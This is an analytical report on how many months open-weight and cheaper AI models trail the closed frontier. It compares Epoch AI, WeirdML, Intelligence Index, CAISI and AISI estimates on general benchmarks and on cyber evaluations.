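# How long open-weight and low-cost AI models take to match the frontier

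## What is being measured, and why it matters for control

AI companies distribute their models in two ways. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and users send it requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. For several years the strongest models have mostly been closed, and open-weight models have matched their test scores some months later.

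One such pair is o1-preview, from the American company OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI (2024) offered it through ChatGPT and the API, and five days later set the limit at 50 queries a week. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) after o1-preview. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, the full model that followed o1-preview, and released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell it.

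Whether R1 had caught up depends on the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The research organisation Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks and combines them statistically into a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores below come from two of its model pages, *o1-preview* and *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*.

| Benchmark | o1-preview (Sept 2024) | R1 (Jan 2025) | R1, revised (May 2025) |
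|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 82% | 93% | 97% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 31% | 53% | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50% | 69% | 76% |
| SimpleBench (conceptual reasoning) | 42% | 31% | 41% |
| ECI | 134 | 139 | 141 |

R1 comfortably passed o1-preview on the two mathematics tests, and 4.3 months is a fair figure for the lag at those levels. GPQA Diamond gives no lag for this pair because an open-weight model from Meta had already scored 51% in July 2024. On SimpleBench, R1 scored eleven points below o1-preview, and its May revision was still one point behind. The lag was longer on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open-weight model had caught up with the o1 advance eleven months after o1-preview. A lag figure therefore applies only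 to a particular level on a particular test.

The frontier is the best performance that any released model has reached by a given date. This excludes models that developers hold back, which are sometimes their strongest. A follower is a developer or model that reaches a level of performance after someone else has, whether its weights are open or closed. Unless a sentence names another follower, the lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open-weight model reaching it.

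R1's release also changed who could control a model of that ability. OpenAI could limit the use of o1-preview, watch for abuse, ban an account or withdraw the model altogether. DeepSeek gave up those options for every copy that left its servers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes the loss as permanent because users can strip out the safeguards, pass copies on, and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. Open weights also have benefits. A hospital or a ministry can run the model without sending data to the provider, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also needs the weights.

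### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The lag is measured in months. Catch-up progress is the factor by which the minimum training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The third quantity is the fall in the cost of running a model with a given level of ability.

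Catch-up progress includes better algorithms but not better chips, and image recognition shows the difference. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because better algorithms halved the operations needed about every nine months, and better chips doubled the operations a dollar could buy about every two years. Over four years, these trends reduce the cost by factors of about 40 and 4 respectively, or 160 together, which is close to the observed 200. A law that counts operations becomes less effective at the rate algorithms improve, while a developer with a fixed budget gains from both trends.

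Running costs also change independently of the time lag and training compute. VentureBeat reported that when R1 launched, OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (word fragments) of o1's output and DeepSeek charged $2.19, about 27 times less. You couldn't have predicted that ratio from the 4.3-month gap, and you can't tell from either price how much compute went into training the model. A rich follower can match a leader quickly by spending just as much. A leader can also retrain its own old model with a tenth of the compute and never publish it, which lowers the training requirement without giving outsiders anything.

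Each quantity matters for a different part of control. A company or government that restricts access to a capable model wants to know the lag, because that is roughly how long the restriction delays others from getting the same ability. One that regulates models above a certain amount of training compute needs to know the rate of catch-up progress. Running cost affects how many people can use an ability after it has spread, and how many copies they can run.

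### Lag and score gap

On a chart of score against time, the closed frontier is a rising line, and the best open-weight score is a second rising line below and to the right of it. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is the time between the closed frontier reaching a score and the best open-weight model matching it. The score gap is the vertical distance, which is the difference between the best closed and best open-weight scores on one date. When both lines are straight and parallel, the score gap equals the lag multiplied by the slope.

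The score gap can grow while the lag in time stays the same. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A model four months behind the frontier trails by 2 points if the frontier rises 6 points a year, and by almost 5 if it rises 14. The claims that open models are falling further behind and that they are as close as ever can therefore both be right, if the first refers to score and the second to time.

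The same multiplication is a useful check on published figures. Epoch AI put the average lag for January to May 2026 at four months and the average score gap at 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Much of the discrepancy arises because Epoch counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one as soon as the closed one is no longer significantly better. If the open model must instead have a higher estimated score, the lag becomes six months.

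Real frontiers also advance in steps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag looked short but the gap looked large because closed developers had gained nine points in those 3.4 months.

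### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

The 3.4 months in that comparison is a backward-looking lag, meaning the age of the closed frontier that today's best open-weight model matches. The forward-looking lag is the time until followers match today's closed frontier, and it can't be measured yet because no open-weight model has reached 60. The pair from 2024–25 illustrates both lags. In January 2025, R1 matched o1-preview's September 2024 results on those mathematics tests, so the backward-looking lag was 4.3 months. The same interval is o1-preview's forward-looking lag on those tests, which no one could have known in September 2024.

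Averaging the delays for capability levels that closed models reached in the past six months, and that open models have already matched, underestimates the lag. Every catch-up in that sample took less than six months, and the slower ones are missing because they have not happened yet. A backward-looking measure avoids this bias by counting every gap that a new open-weight model closes, however old the gap is. But it measures how followers did against an older frontier, so if followers are slowing down, it will understate how long they will take to match the present one.

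Policymakers nearly always need the forward-looking figure. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Its measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones released up to February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed two months later, with some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Anyone who uses a measured lag as a forecast assumes that the next catch-up will take about as long as the last one.

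### How leaders stay ahead while abilities spread

Pilz and colleagues argue that as training gets cheaper, a dangerous ability will spread to more actors, even though the leaders may keep their advantage. In their model, hardware turns an investment *i*, in dollars, into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn those operations into performance, so that *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve with time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance needs less investment, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more performance, which helps the leaders as much as anyone.

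The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model gains some dangerous ability X once its training passes a certain level. Reaching that level costs $1 billion in year 0, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. Three developers keep their training budgets constant.

| Year | Cost of reaching X | Leader ($100m) | Mid-sized company ($10m) | Small group ($1m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1bn | 10× short | 100× short | 1,000× short |
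| 2 | $100m | reaches X | 10× short | 100× short |
| 4 | $10m | 10× beyond X | reaches X | 10× short |
| 6 | $1m | 100× beyond X | 10× beyond X | reaches X |

In every row, the leader can afford ten times as much training as the company, so its lead never shrinks, but all three have X by year 6. The delay between any two of them is the logarithm of the ratio of their budgets divided by the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain. Here, a tenfold budget ratio and a yearly efficiency gain of about 3.2 times give a delay of two years.

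In practice, leaders' budgets grow. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the largest investors doubled their spending on training every two years. If the leader in the example does the same, it reaches X about half a year sooner, and by year 6 its advantage over the company has grown from 10 times to 80 times. This extra spending advances the frontier but does not delay the company, which still reaches X in year 4.

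The model also assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency gains. In practice, leading developers now keep many of their methods secret, and Epoch AI notes that some algorithmic advances help mainly at large scale. Both facts would lengthen the delays for small budgets. The model further assumes that developers can use only models they have trained themselves, but open weights let them use other developers' models, which shortens the delays. If the leader in the example published its model in year 2, the small group would have X in year 2 instead of year 6, and would need only the money to run it. Falling training costs thus set an outer limit on how long an ability can stay with a few developers, but a single open release can make it available to others immediately.

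The more serious dispute is about the performance effect. A tenfold advantage in compute matters less if each further tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects "meek" models, trained with modest resources, to approach the best ones as returns diminish in this way. Pilz and colleagues accept the mechanism. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that no amount of spending could produce a meaningful lead. General-purpose models do not look close to such a ceiling so far, because the frontier has kept rising in a straight line on the ECI since late 2024. The dispute matters less for the control of X than it seems, because the access effect operates either way. But diminishing returns would take away the leaders' margin, and with it their ability to use better models against worse ones.

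Specialised models are one exception to the rule that leaders reach a capability first, because they may have dangerous abilities even at small scale. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used.

A chokepoint is a scarce input or gateway that lets someone control a capability, such as the API of a closed model or the large computing clusters that train frontier models. Both of these work best while few developers have the capability. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". They want governments to use it for testing, sharing information with the leading developers and building defences. Some of those defences are also chokepoints, such as controls on laboratory equipment and the screening of DNA orders,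 and they keep working after the model has spread. In cybersecurity, the leaders' stronger models might find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them using weaker models. Defence may be harder in biology, since even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one helped to design.

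## How far open-weight models trail on general benchmarks

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on general benchmarks in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Most of the spread comes from differences in how close an open-weight model must come to a closed one to count as having caught up, and in whether developers could see the questions before the test.

### Epoch AI's day-by-day method

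Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months in early 2026, based on 148 daily measurements from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the open-weight model released by then with the highest ECI score, found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better, and counted the days from that date to the day being measured. The score gap over the same period averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

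ECI scores are estimates from incomplete and noisy results. To see how far they could vary, Epoch AI draws results at random from its full set, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and recalculates every model's score from each draw (a method called bootstrapping). The older closed model counts as "not significantly better" if the open-weight model beats it in at least 5% of the draws, so an open-weight model can lose in 94 draws out of 100 and still count as having caught up.

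Epoch AI compares the two models within each draw, which cancels the uncertainty their scores share. In its May 2026 table, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty interval of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, with an interval of 150.8 to 161.4. Taken separately, the intervals overlap so much that the models look indistinguishable. But the intervals of most recent models extend six to eight points above their scores, which suggests that much of the uncertainty shifts all the scores together.

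For example, the closed frontier stood at 150.0 when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5 on 18 November. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The frontier had passed that level 153 days earlier, so the lag was 5.0 months. The lag is probably shorter under the 5% rule. If Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in one draw out of twenty, the count starts on 11 December instead, when GPT-5.2 Pro raised the frontier again, and the lag drops to 4.3 months.

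Between open-weight releases, the lag grows by a day each day. No open-weight model in the table overtook Kimi K2.6 before the window closed on 28 May, and by then its lag had reached 6.3 months on the estimated scores. A new closed model changes the score gap but not the lag. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6, the score gap rose from 6.1 to 7.8 points, while the lag grew by one day as usual. An average over five months therefore depends partly on when models were released.

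The previous section showed that the frontier gains one point about every 26 days, so a gap of 8 points equals a lag of nearly seven months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points equals 6.0 to 9.4 months. Even the lower end is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of four months, mainly because the 5% rule counts an open-weight model as having caught up when it is still two or three points behind. This shortens the estimated lag by about two months, from six to four. Rounding and the uneven timing of releases can account for the remaining month between six and nearly seven. Four months is therefore a generous estimate, close to the earliest catch-up that the data allow, and six months is a better estimate of when followers had probably drawn level.

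Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, covered January 2023 to October 2025. Its headline figure was three months, and the detailed calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The later estimate of four months is well within that interval, so the difference between the two averages is weak evidence that the lag has grown. The methods also differ, because in 2025 Epoch AI averaged over score levels instead of days. This left out levels that no open-weight model had yet reached, which tended to shorten the estimated lag. Missing data tended to lengthen it, because Epoch AI did not yet have enough results to score recent open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

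The 2025 average also covers very different cases. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and the gap stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, then the best model with downloadable weights, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 29 on MATH Level 5. R1 arrived a few weeks after o1 and closed much of that gap.

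### The lag at ten open-weight releases

A new open-weight model rarely has exactly the same score as an older closed one, so analysts must choose which date to measure the lag from. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 describes three options: counting from the frontier model just above the new model, from the one just below it, or from a smooth line fitted through the frontier. Counting from the model above gives a shorter lag than counting from the one below.

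The table applies the first two options to ten models that were the leading open-weight models when they were released. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 list. They differ slightly from the May scores because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as results come in. The lags are calculated from the release dates.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | Months since a closed model first scored higher | Months since release of the frontier model just below |
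|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 133.1 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (revised) | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
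| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

On this index, the lag was shortest for Llama 3.1-405B and R1, at about a month. It grew after R1, and since May 2025 it has varied between three and seven months with no clear trend. The lag in R1's row depends heavily on the starting date, because R1 scored about halfway between o1-mini, which OpenAI had released 130 days earlier, and o1, released only 34 days earlier.

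scaling01 prefers the fitted line, which doesn't depend so heavily on where the steps fall. But it can put the frontier above anything that users could get. By Epoch AI's fitted line, the frontier reached Kimi K2.6's score at the end of August 2025, which gives a lag of 7.6 months. That is longer than either figure in the table. The reason is that closed developers fell below their own trend that autumn: on 7 October the line stood at 152.4, while the best released model, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.3.

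Since DeepSeek-V3's release in December 2024, the lag has shrunk on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index but grown on the ECI. yaroslavvb found 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that set a record on the Intelligence Index, and measured each one's lag from the first closed model with an equal or higher score. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 trailed by only 3.4 months, and later models trailed by more.

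The older part of that disagreement probably comes from the way the Intelligence Index scores old models. The version that yaroslavvb used applies current, difficult benchmarks to every model back to 2023. Early models all score low on these, and yaroslavvb warns that their order is noisy. The index rates DeepSeek-V3 equal to Claude 3 Opus, a closed model that the ECI places almost seven points below DeepSeek-V3. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all historical models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is designed for the models of its time. The ECI links models that took different tests, so it is the better guide to 2024. This objection is not a reason to dismiss the short lags of 2026, because the Intelligence Index uses tests suited to those models.

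### Counting crossings on 17 benchmarks

The team that runs WeirdML, the machine-learning test from the previous section, measured the lag in 2026 on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, without combining the scores into an index. The organisers of a private benchmark don't publish its questions, so that developers cannot easily train on them.

On most of the benchmarks, the team set a threshold at every five percentage points. The lag is the time from the first closed model to pass a threshold to the first open-weight model to pass it. If the same two models set the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counted the pair once. It dated each result by the open-weight release, so the lag is backward-looking. The team analyzed about 110 crossings.

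Open-weight models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. The lag on both sets was shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real. The lag on the ECI was also at a low point when R1 came out, but most of its increase since then had happened by the end of 2025.

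One of the private benchmarks comes from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When the study appeared, the newest Chinese open-weight model that METR had tested was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025. Its horizon was about an hour, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released more than eight months earlier.

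The method tends to produce longer lags than a comparison of two models would, because a strong open-weight release can cross several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to pass a threshold that a closed model had passed about ten months earlier. That threshold was lower than K2.5's own score, and K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind the frontier. Counting the ten months is legitimate, since open-weight models lacked that level for that long, but the figure is not the age of the closed model that K2.5 matched.

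Lucky scores also lengthen the measured lag. The first model to pass a threshold has often scored a little above its true ability. Benchmark organisers usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed developers have more chances to pass early by luck. The team acknowledges this bias but did not correct for it.

Missing models are harder to deal with. A crossing is accurate only if the organisers tested the models that would have crossed the threshold first, and many benchmarks lack results for some models. The team rejected a threshold when an untested model would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, made these judgements and wrote a justification for each. The team overruled some of them, always to include a crossing that Claude had excluded. Another team could reasonably choose a different set of crossings, but the data, code and justifications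 are public, so it could check every decision.

The scores vary in quality. On six of the 17 benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons), a single independent tester ran every model in the same way. Much of the data from 2023 and 2024 comes from developers' own reports, so the study is more reliable on the current lag than on the early part of its trend.

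### Why the lag is longer on private tests

Two things can raise a model's score on a public test without making it equally better at work the test doesn't cover. The questions and answers may end up in the training data, so that the model partly remembers them. Developers can also try many versions of a model and keep whatever raises the score, a practice called hill-climbing. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do more hill-climbing on public benchmarks than closed ones, and gives this as a reason why its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low.

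The WeirdML team shares the suspicion, but its comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on the test, because private benchmarks differ from public ones in other ways. Careful organisers keep their questions secret by running open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data. Faulty set-ups at these hosts can lower the scores of open-weight models but not closed ones. Some closed developers also had an advantage on private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI tests had some exposure through the closed models' APIs. Either could have raised closed models' scores and lengthened the measured lag. All three benchmarks that the team classed as reasoning are private, so part of the longer lag on private benchmarks may reflect weaker reasoning in open-weight models.

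The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April, on cloud servers itself. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA Diamond to make sure the set-up worked. It committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not choose them by their results. The table gives five of them, with two closed models for comparison.

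| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

On the public science and mathematics tests, V4 Pro kept up with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released eleven weeks earlier. On the two private tests, whose questions are unpublished, it trailed by 16 and 17 points. Scores on those public tests are close partly because models that all score above 90% have little room to differ. The two software tests are a better comparison because V4 Pro scores well below the maximum on both. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public one and 16 on the private one.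 Training on the public test would produce this pattern, although the tasks also differ, since PortBench involves translating command-line tools from one programming language to another.

CAISI combined its results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model answers correctly with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On any given task, Opus 4.6 therefore has about three times V4 Pro's odds of success, and GPT-5.5 has about twelve times V4 Pro's odds.

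On this scale, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI read DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks as putting the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that V4 trails the frontier by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The two indices bring the number of estimates for this model to five.

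| Basis of the estimate | Closed models at the same level | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, as read by CAISI | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| ECI, September 2026 scores | just below GPT-5 | 8.5 months (arithmetic) |

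The last two rows show that CAISI and Epoch AI agree about V4 Pro, even though CAISI's estimate of eight months is twice Epoch AI's average of four. The ECI puts V4 Pro at 149.2, just below the 150.0 that GPT-5 had reached in August 2025. Epoch AI's average is lower because of the 5% rule and because it follows the best open-weight model. V4 Pro was not the best, because Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, had a higher score.

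The WeirdML team suspects that the lag is longer on real work than on private benchmarks. Open-weight developers may train on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, even without seeing the questions. Closed developers have more paying customers and learn from how those customers use their models. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

### Closed models that nobody outside can use

All these lags are measured from the date a closed developer releases a model. Developers have their models before then, and may never release some of them. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its index covers only models with enough public test results. If a developer had an ability three months before releasing it, the actual lag behind that developer was three months longer than the measured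 one.

OpenAI's o3 shows roughly how large this effect can be. Epoch AI dates its publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025. The first open-weight model with a higher ECI score was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after its publication. The longer figure assumes that the December version was already as good as the one OpenAI released. Epoch AI gives no ECI score to some other models, such as Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician from May 2026, which it lists as unreleased.

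Developers sometimes announce an open-weight model before they publish its weights. The research firm RedMonk finds that this delay is growing and that the reasons for it are shifting from safety reviews to commercial decisions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese summary of its work. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. Dating a model by its announcement when the weights come later understates its lag behind the frontier, because nobody can run a private copy until the weights are out.

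### Results from the second half of 2026

Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was the largest advance by an open-weight model on the ECI since R1. It beat the previous open-weight record by more than five points and cut the lag from GLM-5.2's 6.9 months to 4.4. The lag would probably be shorter under the 5% rule, because K3's interval overlaps heavily with GPT-5.4 Pro's. If the two models count as level, the lag at release was under three months.

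Other tests were less favourable to K3. According to @IT, RedMonk placed it level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index, which would mean a lag of seven to twelve weeks. But K3 came only tenth on the Vals Index, which is closer to practical work. RedMonk also considered when open-weight models became good enough for everyday professional use. It judged that closed models first reached that standard with the Claude Opus and ChatGPT models of November 2025, and that open-weight models reached it in April 2026, or July at the latest. That is a lag of five to eight months, although it depends on RedMonk's idea of "good enough".

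Open-weight models showed a similar lag on a test unlike the usual benchmarks. Epoch AI tested models' visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs from the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The sample is small, but developers have had little reason to train for furniture assembly.

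By late 2026, the leading Chinese model trailed the leading public model by 18 points on the Intelligence Index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In June, the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 was nine points. Part of the increase comes from tests that Artificial Analysis had added to the index, so the two gaps are not on the same scale. Chinese models do worse on the added tests, one of which measures how often a model invents facts.

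The lag in time was still short by at least one measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. As in June, the lag can be short while the score gap is large if closed developers have just advanced quickly.

### The lag between China and the United States

The lag of Chinese models behind American ones differs from the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, though many writers treat them as the same. The national comparison takes the best model from each country, open or closed, so it counts closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as followers but not American open-weight models such as Llama. Epoch AI finds that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven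 months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI estimates the American lead at roughly eight months.

The lag for Chinese models and the lag for all open-weight models have converged since 2024. When the WeirdML team repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the results were almost the same as for all open-weight models from July 2024 onward, the month Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese lag was clearly longer, because the best open-weight models were not Chinese. This helps explain why Epoch AI's average lag since 2023 is seven months for Chinese models but was only about three for open-weight models. By 2026, RedMonk could name only a few models that were exceptions to China's lead among the largest open-weight models, including Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines and Nvidia's Nemotron.

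The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag could separate again without any change in what Chinese developers can do. The open-weight lag would grow if Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, and it would disappear if an American company published the weights of a frontier model. The Chinese lag would stay the same in both cases.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six, as the United States tightens chip controls and closed developers make their models harder to copy. The lower range is Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models, not Chinese ones. The article also cites Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months as a difference in general intelligence, but Barry measured only cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro can't settle whether the forecast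 is right, because it describes a model that already exists. The lag grows by a day each day until a new release cuts it, so if Chinese developers are slowing down, it will grow for longer than usual between releases.

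## How far open-weight models trail on cyber, biological and chemical abilities

Most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking in 2026. There is less evidence on biology and chemistry. The British and American institutes have tested what the best models know and how readily open-weight models answer sensitive questions, but neither kind of result can be converted into a lag in months.

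General benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests of these abilities, because a developer can raise one ability on its own. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and built it on the same base model. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, every gain came from post-training, which is further training of an existing model on particular kinds of work. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai writes that this ability grew faster than it had expected.

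### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of narrow tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new models with ones it had tested earlier. It grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen of the 70 suit a technical person with little background in security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

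GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of February, so it trailed by four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025 and trailed by five. GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four difficulty levels, so strong results on easy tasks weren't making up for weak results on hard ones, though there were only eight expert tasks. The token limit might have hidden an advantage for closed models if they make better use of long attempts, so AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each. The open models still matched the same closed models.

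The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared the average number of steps completed.

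GLM-5.2 got as far on this network as Opus 4.5, which puts its lag at just under seven months. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore trailed by more than seven months on this network, but the comparison doesn't show how much more.

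AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, so one awkward step in one network can shift the result considerably. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a plan that runs to tens of millions of tokens, which is a general weakness of AI agents and has little to do with security knowledge. But a model needs both skill and persistence to carry out a whole attack unsupervised, so the longer lag may be the better guide for that use.

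In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The newer lags of four and five months on narrow tasks suggest that it has since shortened, but the network result of nearly seven months is within the earlier range. The comparison includes only two new models, so the narrowing is plausible but not firmly established. Any bias in the new figures probably makes them slightly too long, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

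### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The American institute, CAISI, reached the same result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. CAISI used the item response method from the previous section, fitted only to cyber tasks from four benchmarks. Two of them, Cybench and CVE-Bench, are older and help place earlier models on the same scale.

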